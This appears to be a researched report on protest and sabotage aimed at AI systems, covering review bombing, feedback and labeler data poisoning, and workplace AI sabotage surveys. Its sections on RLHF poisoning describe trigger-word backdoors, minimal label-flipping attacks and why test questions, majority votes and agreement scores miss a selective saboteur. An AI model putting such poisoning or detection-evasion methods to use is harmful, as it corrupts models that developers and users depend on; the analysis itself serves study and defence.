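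#DeclineNow also has a serious free-rider problem. A driver who refuses an order raises the pay only for whoever takes it next. Sigg and colleagues found that the campaign always raises average earnings in their model, but that taking part is worthwhile only when there are few spare drivers. When there are many, a driver who refuses an order may wait a long time for another. They suggest that drivers organise themselves into shifts, so that fewer of them compete at any one time.

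DoorDash limits this kind of selectiveness by not showing drivers the full amount of a large tip before they accept an order. It told NPR that it does this because of the number of drivers who would repeatedly decline deliveries, according to KQED's *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike*. Drivers in the same report complained that the lowest base pay had dropped from $3 to as little as $2. The campaign probably earned some drivers more on individual orders, but there is no sign that it changed what DoorDash offered.

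### Attack or bargaining?

Researchers describe the same mathematics in different terms. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" and say members of the collective are legitimately pursuing their own interests, though they acknowledge the methods overlap with data poisoning. Gauthier and colleagues, who build directly on that work, call it "collusion" and compare the collective to a cartel.

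The security researchers Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney, Bruce Schneier and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar questioned the language of attack in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). They argued that attacks on AI systems can serve good ends and that defences against them can help suppress dissent. Karan and colleagues similarly object that calling one side "attackers" and the other "defenders" assumes the system deserves to be defended, but they don't claim that every collective action is beneficial.

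Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues went further in their 2020 paper on Protective Optimization Technologies, the tools mentioned earlier for contesting harmful systems. They wanted people outside a company to be able to correct the harm its system does without the company's cooperation. One of their examples is the congestion that navigation apps cause by sending drivers through residential streets. Residents who don't use the app can't bargain by threatening to leave it. Feeding it false traffic reports might be their only leverage, though this might also send the cars down other people's streets.

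The main weakness of treating all such acts as bargaining is that they often harm people who have no part in the negotiation. If a hidden character makes a freelancer look like a software developer, a client may hire someone who can't do the job, and an honest developer loses the work. Some Uber drivers have logged out together to create a false shortage and trigger higher fares, which passengers then pay. Vincent and colleagues think that whether people see poisoning as dissent or sabotage will depend on the society and the details of the case, and note that American computer-fraud law may apply to some poisoning.

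The distinction between refusing and corrupting gives a clearer answer in most cases. The #DeclineNow drivers were bargaining, because they gave DoorDash no false information and announced a price the company could have chosen to pay. Freelancers who secretly plant a signal and labelers who secretly answer at random aren't bargaining, because their tactics work only while the platform doesn't know about them.

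## How are ratings, reviews and user feedback used in protest?

The drivers in #DeclineNow announced their demand openly, and customers can do the same with star ratings and reviews. A sudden mass of bad ones, posted as protest or punishment, is called *review bombing*. Bad public ratings can hurt an AI product by lowering its standing in an app store, which may put off new users. Ratings given inside the product, such as a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, can also hurt it by entering the data used to train the next version. Protesters have review-bombed well-known apps, usually with little lasting damage. The evidence for harm through training data comes from laboratory experiments.

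### How far one-star reviews can move an app

Suppose an app has N ratings that average r, and protesters add k one-star ratings. If the store counts every rating equally, the new average is

(N × r + k) ÷ (N + k)

Small developers are much more exposed to mass one-star ratings than large ones. The language-learning app Duolingo had 7.1 million iPhone ratings averaging 4.74, according to AppGoblin's *Duolingo*, a page on a small app-tracking site. Another 15,000 one-star ratings would lower that average by less than 0.01, and lowering it to 4 would take about 1.75 million. The same 15,000 would lower the average of a new app with 1,000 ratings from 4.74 to about 1.2.

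App stores rank apps partly by downloads, so a protest through bad reviews can raise an app's ranking. In 2020 the Trump campaign's app received more than 103,000 one-star reviews, and its rating fell to 1.2. Fortune (2020) reported that the app still rose in the rankings because people had to download it before they could review it.

### ChatGPT and the Pentagon

In late February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to give the US Defense Department unrestricted access to its models. Hours later, OpenAI announced that it would supply its own models for classified work. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. Farrant (2026) reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that the campaign accused OpenAI of accepting "any lawful purpose", including killer robots and mass surveillance. According to Open's *'QuitGPT'*, the campaign demanded that OpenAI make a public, legally binding promise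 to have no part in mass domestic surveillance tools or fully autonomous weapons.

One-star reviews of the ChatGPT app rose by 775% on Saturday, February 28, doubled on Sunday and passed 5,000 on Monday, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, published by its analyst Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. The percentages are large partly because the starting point was low. If they all refer to the same count, ChatGPT received only about 50 one-star reviews on the Friday.

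It isn't clear who wrote the reviews. QuitGPT counted cancellations, pledges and shared messages rather than reviews, so many of the reviewers may have acted on their own. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the campaign claimed more than 2.5 million people had done at least one of those things. Even if all of them had been users and had left, they would have made up about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

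US uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled on the Saturday. Daily US users fell by 13% that day and 5% the next, but the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. ChatGPT also fell from first to second in Apple's US chart, behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Claude's downloads were rising steeply at the time, which would explain the change even if the reviews had no effect.

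On the Monday, OpenAI added a clause to its agreement that bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial sources, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026).

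The protesters got part of what they wanted, but the new clause didn't cover autonomous weapons. OpenAI's published contract already barred its system from directing them independently, though only where law or policy required human control. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messaging had raised further doubts about its willingness to do the government's bidding. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) noted that the revised agreement was reportedly still unsigned the day after the announcement.

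The reviews probably contributed little to the change. They passed 5,000 on the same day OpenAI published the new wording, so the negotiations must have started earlier. OpenAI was also facing cancellations, bad press and a rival that was gaining customers.

The uninstalls lasted longer than a weekend. Futurism, using Sensor Tower's data, reports that they were 413% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier and still 132% higher in April. Some of that increase may reflect more people having the app. The rating seems to have been less of a problem. An undated snapshot by Tech Dev Notes, another small tracking site, shows ChatGPT still second in the US with its rating rising.

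### Duolingo's "AI-first" memo

On April 28, 2025, Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, posted a staff memo on LinkedIn. He wrote that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, and that a team could hire only if it couldn't automate more of its work (reproduced in Willison, 2025). One commenter replied, "AI first means people last" (Braun, 2025). Others threatened to cancel their subscriptions or give up their "streaks", the app's count of consecutive days of study.

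The objectors were mainly users who sympathised with the workers or expected the lessons to get worse. They complained on social media, especially TikTok, where the company had lost more than 400,000 followers by May, according to the student newspaper GH Falcon. App store ratings barely changed. In AppGoblin's data, the iPhone rating went from 4.75 to 4.74 over a year that apparently began shortly before the memo, while the share of one-star ratings rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. The Android average rose from 4.67 to 4.77, but those figures seem to start three weeks after the memo and so could miss an early dip.

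Von Ahn softened his tone within a month. In a second post, which Willison also quotes, he said that he didn't see AI as replacing what employees do and that Duolingo was still hiring at the same speed. In August he conceded that the memo "did not give enough context" and said that the company had never laid off full-time staff (Coacci, 2025, *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’*). These assurances were about employees, but the memo's most definite threat was to contractors.

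By April 2026 Duolingo's share price had fallen 80% from its peak. *How Duolingo’s reaction to artificial intelligence illustrates the technology’s double-edged potential* links an initial dip to the backlash, but it dates the peak to May 2025, after the memo, so it is hard to blame the memo for much of the fall. A year on, GH Falcon put the app's daily users at over 50 million. Willison had wondered at the time whether the protest was a real threat to the business or the work of a loud minority, and these numbers suggest the latter.

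### Chinese pupils against DingTalk

The largest of the three rating campaigns targeted DingTalk, an office app owned by Alibaba, and had nothing to do with AI. When COVID-19 closed China's schools in early 2020, many moved lessons to the app, and more than 50 million students used it for classes on the first day back. Students complained that it had spoiled an unexpectedly long holiday, and some objected to extra homework and stuttering video.

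The students wanted the store to remove DingTalk. A rumour was circulating that stores deleted any app rated below one star, but an average can't fall that low because one star is the lowest possible rating. TechNode (2020) reports that the app received over 15,000 one-star reviews and just over 2,000 five-star reviews on February 11. The Independent reports that its rating fell from 4.9 to 1.4. The fall may have been smaller, because TechNode describes the rating as poor even before schools started using the app, since office workers disliked how employers used it to monitor them.

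DingTalk responded with a humorous cartoon music video begging for mercy, which drew nearly 17 million views. Its chief executive said that in the children's place he would probably have given one star too. Pupils offered to give five stars in five instalments. From February 17 the app also received many five-star reviews, some apparently from older people scolding the young. The rating had recovered to 2.6 by February 27 and was still 2.6 on March 5, when more than half of the reviews were one-star, according to a second article in TechNode (2020).

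DingTalk stayed in the app store despite one-star reviews from students. Shine's *Students pan DingTalk with one-star reviews* reported that it was the number one business app even with a score of 2.5. Schools and employers had chosen DingTalk, so pupils had to use it whatever they thought of it. Many people who dislike an AI system also use it because an employer or a government office picked it, so their ratings can embarrass the supplier but don't take away its customers.

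### Telling a protest from a fraud

A store that receives thousands of one-star reviews in a day has to work out whether they come from angry customers or from someone using fake accounts. The most detailed study of this problem is about the video game *The Last of Us Part II*, released in June 2020. Some players objected to its female leads and gay romance, and reportedly organised against it before it came out. Its user score on the review site Metacritic fell below 5 out of 10 in the first days and settled at about 5.7.

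Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, collected 65,466 reviews of the game and analysed the 51,120 in English. They looked for signs of fake reviews, such as near-identical usernames, copied text and padding with repeated words. Only 1,722 reviews, or 3.4%, looked very suspicious. This figure is rough, because a carefully written fake would not show these signs and a real person who typed "horrible horrible horrible" could be flagged.

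Of the accounts that reviewed the game in English, 79% had never reviewed anything else. A fraud filter might well treat that as proof of a fake campaign, but those accounts gave the game an average of 5.15, slightly higher than the 4.63 from experienced reviewers. Many had come to defend the game, often mainly to rebut the reviewers attacking it. Apart from their opinions, the two groups behaved much alike. DingTalk's older defenders seem to have done something similar, and their five-star ratings were no better a guide to the app than the pupils' one-star ratings.

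Paid fraud usually raises ratings, which makes it look different from protest. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes black markets in which sellers offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Such fraud is also very common. The review site Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews and said that more than one in ten reviews it received last year were fake (NewsIreland.EU, *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews*, 2026). A wave of bad ratings after a news story is therefore more likely to be a protest than a steady trickle of praise is to be honest, although a business can also pay for attacks on a rival.

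The subject of a review is a poor clue to its honesty. *Using Deep Networks and Transfer Learning to Address Disinformation* (2019) recommends separating on-topic from off-topic reviews as a way to find inauthentic campaigns, and reports that one classifier did this for film reviews with 99.5% accuracy in early tests. But sorting by topic would flag a ChatGPT subscriber who sincerely gives one star over a military contract, and would miss a competitor's hired reviewer who complains of crashes that never happened.

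Stores and review sites mostly remove suspect reviews, delay them or give them less weight. Google blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews on its Android app store in 2025, both inflated and deflated, and says it prevented an average drop of half a star for apps targeted by review bombing. It doesn't explain how it separates protest from spam, so some of the blocked ratings may have been honest. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) reports that Metacritic has used a 48-hour wait after a game's release and a weighted score, and describes judging which reviews are valid as highly subjective. A wait after release stops people from condemning a game they can't yet have played, but it wouldn't prevent a protest against a chatbot they have used for years.

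Cantone and colleagues doubt that suppressing review bombs works overall, because the damage to the site's reputation is done by the time the press notices, and early removal can look like taking the company's side. Their objection is reasonable when the reviewers are real people, but much weaker for bought reviews, since no one's opinion is lost when a site deletes them.

### How a thumbs-up becomes training data

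Star ratings in a store don't normally change the AI model behind the app. A click on the thumbs beside an answer might. Besides the comparisons they buy from labelers, many developers collect ordinary users' approvals and disapprovals and periodically retrain on them. Each record contains the user's prompt x, the model's answer y and the verdict. Training then adjusts a quantity that compares the new model with the old one:

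r = log(π_new(y | x) ÷ π_old(y | x))

Here π is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. A thumbs-up pushes r above zero, which makes the answer more likely in future, and a thumbs-down does the opposite. If a thumbs-up doubled an answer's probability from 10% to 20%, r would be log 2, or about 0.69.

Developers have generally considered it safe to train models on user feedback. One user's ratings should have little effect among millions, users can't write the answers they rate, and many researchers thought that such training changed a model's tone more than its knowledge. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested those assumptions. Its simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the replies, so he had to get the model to produce a falsehood before he could approve it.

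They mixed 200 such ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

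Diluting the bad ratings helped little. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones concern other matters and so don't cancel them. As with the 250 poisoned documents, success may depend on the number of bad ratings rather than their share.

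The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With training sets of up to 5,000 ratings, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, only 16% of its answers were false. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after just 200 bad ratings. The model had presumably seen plenty of insecure code already and needed few ratings to start producing it, whereas the animal was new to it.

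The training method also made a large difference. When trained with a common alternative that uses pairs of answers, the model picked the false statement about the animal in only 11% of multiple-choice tests and produced it in 5% of open answers. These effects are far smaller than 51% or 65%, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

The researchers simulated the ratings and used models whose parameters are public, not a commercial product. They acknowledge that companies may have safeguards they couldn't test. A company could, for instance, limit how much any one account's ratings count, or discard feedback on prompts that look rigged. The experiment also provides little evidence about angry users who click thumbs-down on everything. Their ratings don't favour any particular answer, so they would probably add noise or make the company distrust thumbs-down ratings.

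### When is a review sabotage?

An honest bad review is not sabotage, even when its author hopes it will cost the company money. The reviewer states an objection openly, and readers can decide whether they share it. Thousands of people agreeing to post such reviews on the same day is not sabotage either, just as a march is not.

The best argument against this view is that shoppers use the average rating to judge quality, and a one-star rating over a military contract makes the average less useful for that. This is a real drawback, but Cantone and colleagues point out that people use reviews to make moral judgements as well as technical ones, and some shoppers do want to know what a company does with its technology. Those who don't can disregard the complaint if it is explained in a written review, but not if the reviewer leaves only a star rating.

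The pupils who campaigned against DingTalk are harder to classify, because they were trying to get a system shut down. But they were asking the app store to do it, and the store could and did refuse, so the campaign was a petition. Any pupil who opened several accounts to vote more than once was cheating.

Protest reviews are unacceptable when they deceive people who depend on them, for example by inventing an experience or making one person look like many. In 2024, people who were tired of tourists organised fake reviews to mislead AI recommendations (CCM, *Fake Reviews to Fool AI*, 2024). Their grievance may have been fair, but the visitors who trusted the advice had only planned a trip. Some activists also reject this kind of deception. Resistance Kitty's *RSG #16* (2025) promises in its title to turn corporate reviews into "acts of sabotage", but it rules out fake reviews, invented experiences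 and coordinated deception, which leaves only ordinary criticism.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer rates only that answer, whereas an app store rating can reasonably cover the company as well as the app. Someone who gives a good answer a thumbs-down because they dislike the company is submitting false data, though one such click does almost no harm. Repeatedly approving answers that one knows to be false, so that the model will repeat them to other people, is sabotage.

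## What could aggrieved data labelers do to a model?

Developers pay data labelers for their judgements and deliberately train models on them, whereas they can discount a user's thumbs-down. In experiments, falsely labeling a few per cent of the data planted a hidden fault in a chatbot. As of December 2026 there appears to be no confirmed public case of a labeler sabotaging a commercial model over a grievance, although many labelers have serious complaints about their pay and treatment.

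### Who does the work

People have to sort and annotate material before a model can learn to write, for example, an autopsy report (Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, 2025). Developers usually hire these people through other companies. Sama, which has an office in Nairobi, has worked for Meta and OpenAI. GlobalLogic, owned by Hitachi, supplies raters to Google. Scale AI recruits through online platforms such as Outlier.

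Data labelers' pay varies enormously. Kenyan labelers often earn a few dollars a day (Koebler, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026), while recruiters now offer lawyers $400 an hour (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). At five dollars a day, a Kenyan labeler would need 80 days to earn $400.

Ratings alone produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough, and a computer can't test a financial analysis the way it can check whether code runs. AI companies therefore pay professionals for the expensive work of writing detailed criteria that developers use to score a model's answers. Mercor, which supplies these professionals, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them".

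Many of the new recruits are laid-off professionals, underemployed writers or recent graduates, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The Chinese feature follows one of them, a content marketer it calls Katya. She said she had lost her job because of ChatGPT and that Mercor was now inviting her to train a model to do that job. She found this depressing but enjoyed the work and thought it paid well.

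### What labelers have demanded

Some of the best first-hand accounts come from the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers research their own workplaces. One contributor, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day in Kenya annotating pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job sexting with lonely strangers as the human behind AI sex bots. He told Koebler that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, better mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Sama has faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and the trauma that graphic material causes its workers.

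Google's raters had a dispute over the right to discuss pay. In February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a federal complaint alleging that GlobalLogic had banned talk of wages on its internal social channels after a rater, Ricardo Levario, raised the subject, and had then fired him (Eidelson 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Google replied that Hitachi was responsible for its own employees' conditions. In April the raters published a letter demanding fairer pay. The Nation (2025) reported that raters hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. According to the magazine, the workers also had little legal recourse, because the Trump administration had incapacitated the labor board that hears such complaints.

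The suits against Scale AI have produced more money. In December 2024 a former worker, Steve McKinney, accused the company of wrongly classifying its labelers as independent contractors and docking their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. A court has preliminarily approved the settlement, which covers only people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Another suit alleged that workers had to immerse themselves in traumatic scenarios without mental health support. Gazetteer SF reports that a federal investigation into Scale's labor practices was dropped, and quotes the company as saying that feedback from its workers is "overwhelmingly positive".

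The newest disputes concern surveillance and isolation. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) reported on October 27 that Scale had been accused of spying on its AI trainers. The privacy group noyb had filed five complaints about tracking and biometric checks on Outlier (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*). A month later, more than a hundred people joined the online launch of Data Workers United, a global network that plans to support labelers in disputes. One participant asked how to organise where no community exists yet, and a Venezuelan colleague advised them to start by talking to others (Dachwitz, 2026, *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*). That can be difficult because many labelers have signed agreements not to discuss their work, and the same isolation would make it hard to organise sabotage.

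### How a preference becomes a score

A labeler typically sees a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The scoring model that developers train on these choices is called a *reward model*, and it gives each answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, a labeler has a 50% chance of choosing A. If A leads by 2 points, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities best fit the labelers' choices. While the chatbot trains, the reward model uses what it learned from each labeler to score new answers that no person has rated, so she influences the scores of far more answers than she saw.

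False labels do less harm when they are scattered. Suppose honest labelers prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. If a tenth of the workforce starts choosing at random, A's share falls to 77%. If they instead choose the response they think is worse, it falls to 74%. The reward model still learns that A is better, but by a smaller margin.

A saboteur can be much more effective if she picks a subject that hardly anyone else gives an opinion on. If she adds a secret word to her prompts, she supplies all the evidence about what that word means. Small groups gain power over a learning system through rare signals for the same reason.

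### The secret-word experiment and its successors

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a labeler trying to plant a backdoor in a model. They took about 42,500 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to make chatbots less harmful. In some of them, they added a secret trigger word to the prompt and marked the more harmful answer as the better one.

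Altering 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, was enough to mislead the reward model. When prompts contained the word, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 73% to about 43%, which is worse than guessing. Raising the share to 10% cut accuracy by only about 15 more points. Accuracy didn't fall on ordinary prompts, so a routine test would have missed the problem. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) also found that poisoned preferences left performance on clean data unchanged.

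Corrupting the chatbot itself was much harder and took about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, although 3% was enough when the saboteur concentrated on a single topic, murder. Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They had also made the attack easier by assuming that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages of training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small today.

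Whether 5% is practical depends on the size of the project. The Nation says GlobalLogic employs about 1,400 raters for Google. On a project that size, it would take 70 people if everyone did an equal share. On a project with 20 specialists, one person could do it alone. The move towards expert work may have made individual labelers more dangerous, especially if a single list of criteria is used to score many answers.

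Later researchers asked how few labels a saboteur could get away with changing. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, considered a labeler who can change only her choices and not the text. They showed how to achieve the same effect as existing attacks with fewer false labels, particularly when the reward model judges answers on few features compared with the size of the dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived a minimum for a simplified model trained directly on preferences:

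number of flipped labels ≥ G ÷ 2β

G measures how strongly the honest data steers the model away from the saboteur's goal, and β is a training setting that limits each label's influence. A goal that conflicts with most of the honest data therefore needs more false labels, and some goals can't be achieved by any attack of a given size.

Both studies assume an attacker who can see the whole dataset and choose which labels to flip. A real labeler sees only the tasks assigned to her, so these results describe the worst case and probably overstate what she could do.

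Other theorists have studied how much one labeler can achieve by exaggerating. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that in the worst case a single dishonest labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, she claims a strong preference about something that matters to nobody, including her. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if every labeler always chooses the same way on a given question, nobody can exaggerate by choosing an answer more often, and training approaches a rule that nobody can game. But such a rule only removes the reward for misreporting what you want, so a labeler who wants the model to be bad still has no reason to be honest.

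### Sabotage, or just a bad day?

Most bad labels probably aren't sabotage. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation standards among the workers' problems. Any of these could cause someone who is trying hard to make mistakes.

The causes of bad labels tend to leave different traces. A tired labeler gets worse as the shift goes on, and a hasty one finishes implausibly fast. A labeler who honestly disagrees will usually do so consistently and can explain why. Labelers who paste in answers from the same chatbot may all make the same mistakes, which can look like a conspiracy. Deliberate sabotage should be more selective. *RLHFPoison* (2023) found that carefully chosen false rankings were much more effective than random ones at making a model write longer answers. A clever saboteur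 could still imitate carelessness, and random clicking looks the same whether the labeler is spiteful or bored.

The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that sabotage never happens. A company that finds bad labels can delete them and close the account without learning the motive, and it has little reason to publicise it. Sabotage may still be rare, because labelers need the money and know how easily they can lose the work. Saboteurs also usually target whoever wronged them, which is hard when they don't know who that is. Katya was never told whose model she was training, and the supervisors spoke only of "the client".

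### What quality checks miss

Companies often check labelers' work by hiding *test questions*, whose answers they already know, among the real tasks. Suppose a labeler does 1,000 tasks, 50 of them tests, and an honest person gets 10% of the tests wrong, or five on average. A saboteur who deliberately spoils 5% of her work would average about seven mistakes on the tests, which an honest person could easily make by bad luck. If she spoils only tasks on a subject that the tests don't cover, she makes no extra mistakes on the tests.

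Companies can also give the same task to several people and take the majority's answer. In the worst case, where dishonest labelers all pick the same wrong answer, three votes per task produce a wrong result with probability

3f² − 2f³

where f is the dishonest share of the workforce and honest labelers are always right. If f is 5%, only 0.7% of the results are wrong. If it is 30%, about 22% are wrong, and at 60% the figure is 65%, so the vote now makes things worse. Overlap is therefore a good defence against a lone saboteur and a poor one against a workforce with a common grievance. It is also expensive. A three-hour task for a lawyer on $400 an hour costs $1,200 once and $3,600 in triplicate. In the dataset Rando and Tramèr used, a single person had written each prompt and ranked the answers.

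Overlapping labels also let a company calculate an *agreement score*, often Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, two labelers who agree on 80% of comparisons score 0.6 if random clicking would produce 50% agreement. A low score can expose a labeler who keeps voting against the others. But the score measures consistency, not whether the answers are right, so labelers who all cheat in the same way score well. They can do this without conspiring. If a company docks everyone's pay for slow work, they may all stop checking facts and choose whichever answer sounds more confident.

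Labelers can also disagree honestly, so low agreement scores are hard to interpret. Fendley and colleagues note that poisoned examples are harder to detect when their labels would look correct to a person. Almost any choice looks defensible when a labeler is asked which of two polite answers is more helpful.

A developer can instead limit the damage without identifying a culprit. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest learning each labeler's preferences separately and taking the median, which one extreme person can barely move, though this fails once most labelers are dishonest. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing or giving less weight to the comparisons that would do the most harm if someone had flipped them. This method requires the developer to guess the maximum number of false labels in advance. If it removes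 5% of the comparisons and nobody was cheating, it has thrown away some of its most informative data.

### Lost pay and closed accounts

Withheld pay gives labelers a particularly strong motive, because they can see the loss and which company caused it. McKinney alleged in a lawsuit that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). A suit against its rival Surge AI alleges unpaid training and testing, as Dzieza reported in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*. In the factories that Greenberg studied, a pay cut with a curt explanation led to more theft than the same cut with a careful explanation. An algorithm that docks pay without explanation resembles the curt case. Nobody seems to have tested whether labelers'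 accuracy falls after a pay cut, though a platform could easily do so using its own records.

Losing the work suddenly can be just as upsetting. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it had been cancelled. She said there had been "no warning, no security, nothing," and she had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.

Cutting off labelers without notice protects the company in the short term, because they can't spoil any more work once they lose access. But platforms often rehire the same people. Within days, Mercor offered Katya another project, which she took because she was afraid of losing out again. The induction was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. Working like this could easily lead to bad labels, even from someone who doesn't want revenge.

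## What do aggrieved employees do, from quiet sabotage to leaks?

Most employees who resent AI at work avoid it, complain or sign a petition. A few leak documents, and very few are known to have damaged an AI system. The widely quoted survey figure that nearly a third of office workers admit to sabotage is inflated, because it includes a great deal that isn't sabotage.

### The 29% who admitted to sabotage

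In April 2026 Writer, which sells AI software to large businesses, published a survey it had run with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. In it, 29% of 1,200 employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Among Generation Z employees, the figure was 44%. Writer's examples of sabotage were entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds skipping AI training, ignoring company guidelines and, in extreme cases, tampering with performance metrics to make the tools look bad.

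Of these acts, only the tampering is clearly sabotage. An employee who openly refuses to use a chatbot is withholding her cooperation. One who pastes a confidential contract into his own ChatGPT account may cause a serious leak, but he is probably just trying to finish his work sooner. Many employees who use their own accounts are keener on AI than their employers. An MIT study cited by Fortune (2026) found that staff at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions.

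The previous year's survey, Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), gives a better idea of what the headline number contains. Of the 800 American employees it covers, 31% admitted to sabotage. It reports that 27% had put company information into an unapproved tool, 20% were using tools their employer didn't permit, and 16% had known of an AI security leak and not reported it. "1 out of 10" said they were tampering with metrics, deliberately producing poor output, refusing to use AI or refusing training. This could mean one in ten for each act or for all four together. Only tampering with metrics and deliberately producing poor output are attempts to make AI perform badly or appear to. Between 10% and 20% of employees had done at least one of those two if the figure applies to each act, and no more than 10% had if it covers all four.

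The 2026 figures are also hard to reconcile. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) says that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. Writer gives this as its first example of sabotage, yet only 29% of employees admitted to sabotage of any kind. At least 6% must therefore have entered such information without admitting to sabotage, presumably because they didn't think of it that way.

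It is also unclear whether sabotage is increasing. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* compares the 44% for Generation Z with 41% a year earlier. But the main text of the 2025 report gives 41% for Generation Z and Millennials combined, so the rise may come from comparing different age groups. Among all employees the figure fell slightly, from 31% to 29%, but the survey also expanded from the United States to several other countries. Writer's press release lists Ireland and the Benelux countries among them, but its *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) omits those and lists Australia.

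The choice of respondents limits the survey more than the choice of countries. Writer surveyed only employees who already used generative AI at work, which excluded anyone who refused it completely. The respondents worked in human resources, finance, customer support, law, marketing and sales. They can make a company's AI project fail by ignoring it, but hardly any of them could access a model's code or training data. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about the engineers and researchers who could do the most harm.

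TechCentral cautions readers that Writer sells an AI platform. The company has an interest in the problem because it proposes an approved, centrally supervised tool as the answer to unapproved ones. In its survey, 76% of executives said they consider employee sabotage a serious threat to their company's future, but some of them probably had in mind something more serious than the use of an unapproved chatbot.

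### Why they say they do it

In 2026, 30% of self-described saboteurs said they didn't want AI to take their job, according to *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026). They also cited security risks (28%), AI diminishing their value or creativity (26%), and a badly executed company strategy (26%). ITPro reports that 20% complained of extra work.

If 30% of the 29% who admitted to sabotage cited fear for their jobs, they make up about 9% of all employees, far below the headline figure. Some of the other reasons aren't grievances. Avoiding a tool because it might expose customers' data, for example, is a precaution. Charles Radclyffe, who runs an AI software firm, told ITPro that much of this supposed sabotage is a rational response to how companies introduce AI, and that managers should ask whether the tool is any good.

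The fear about jobs is reasonable. In the same survey, 60% of executives said they planned to lay off employees who couldn't or wouldn't use AI, but EMARKETER reports that only 27% of employees thought refusing could get them fired. Many employees could soon lose their jobs without expecting it, and Greenberg's factory study suggests that how executives deliver bad news affects how people react.

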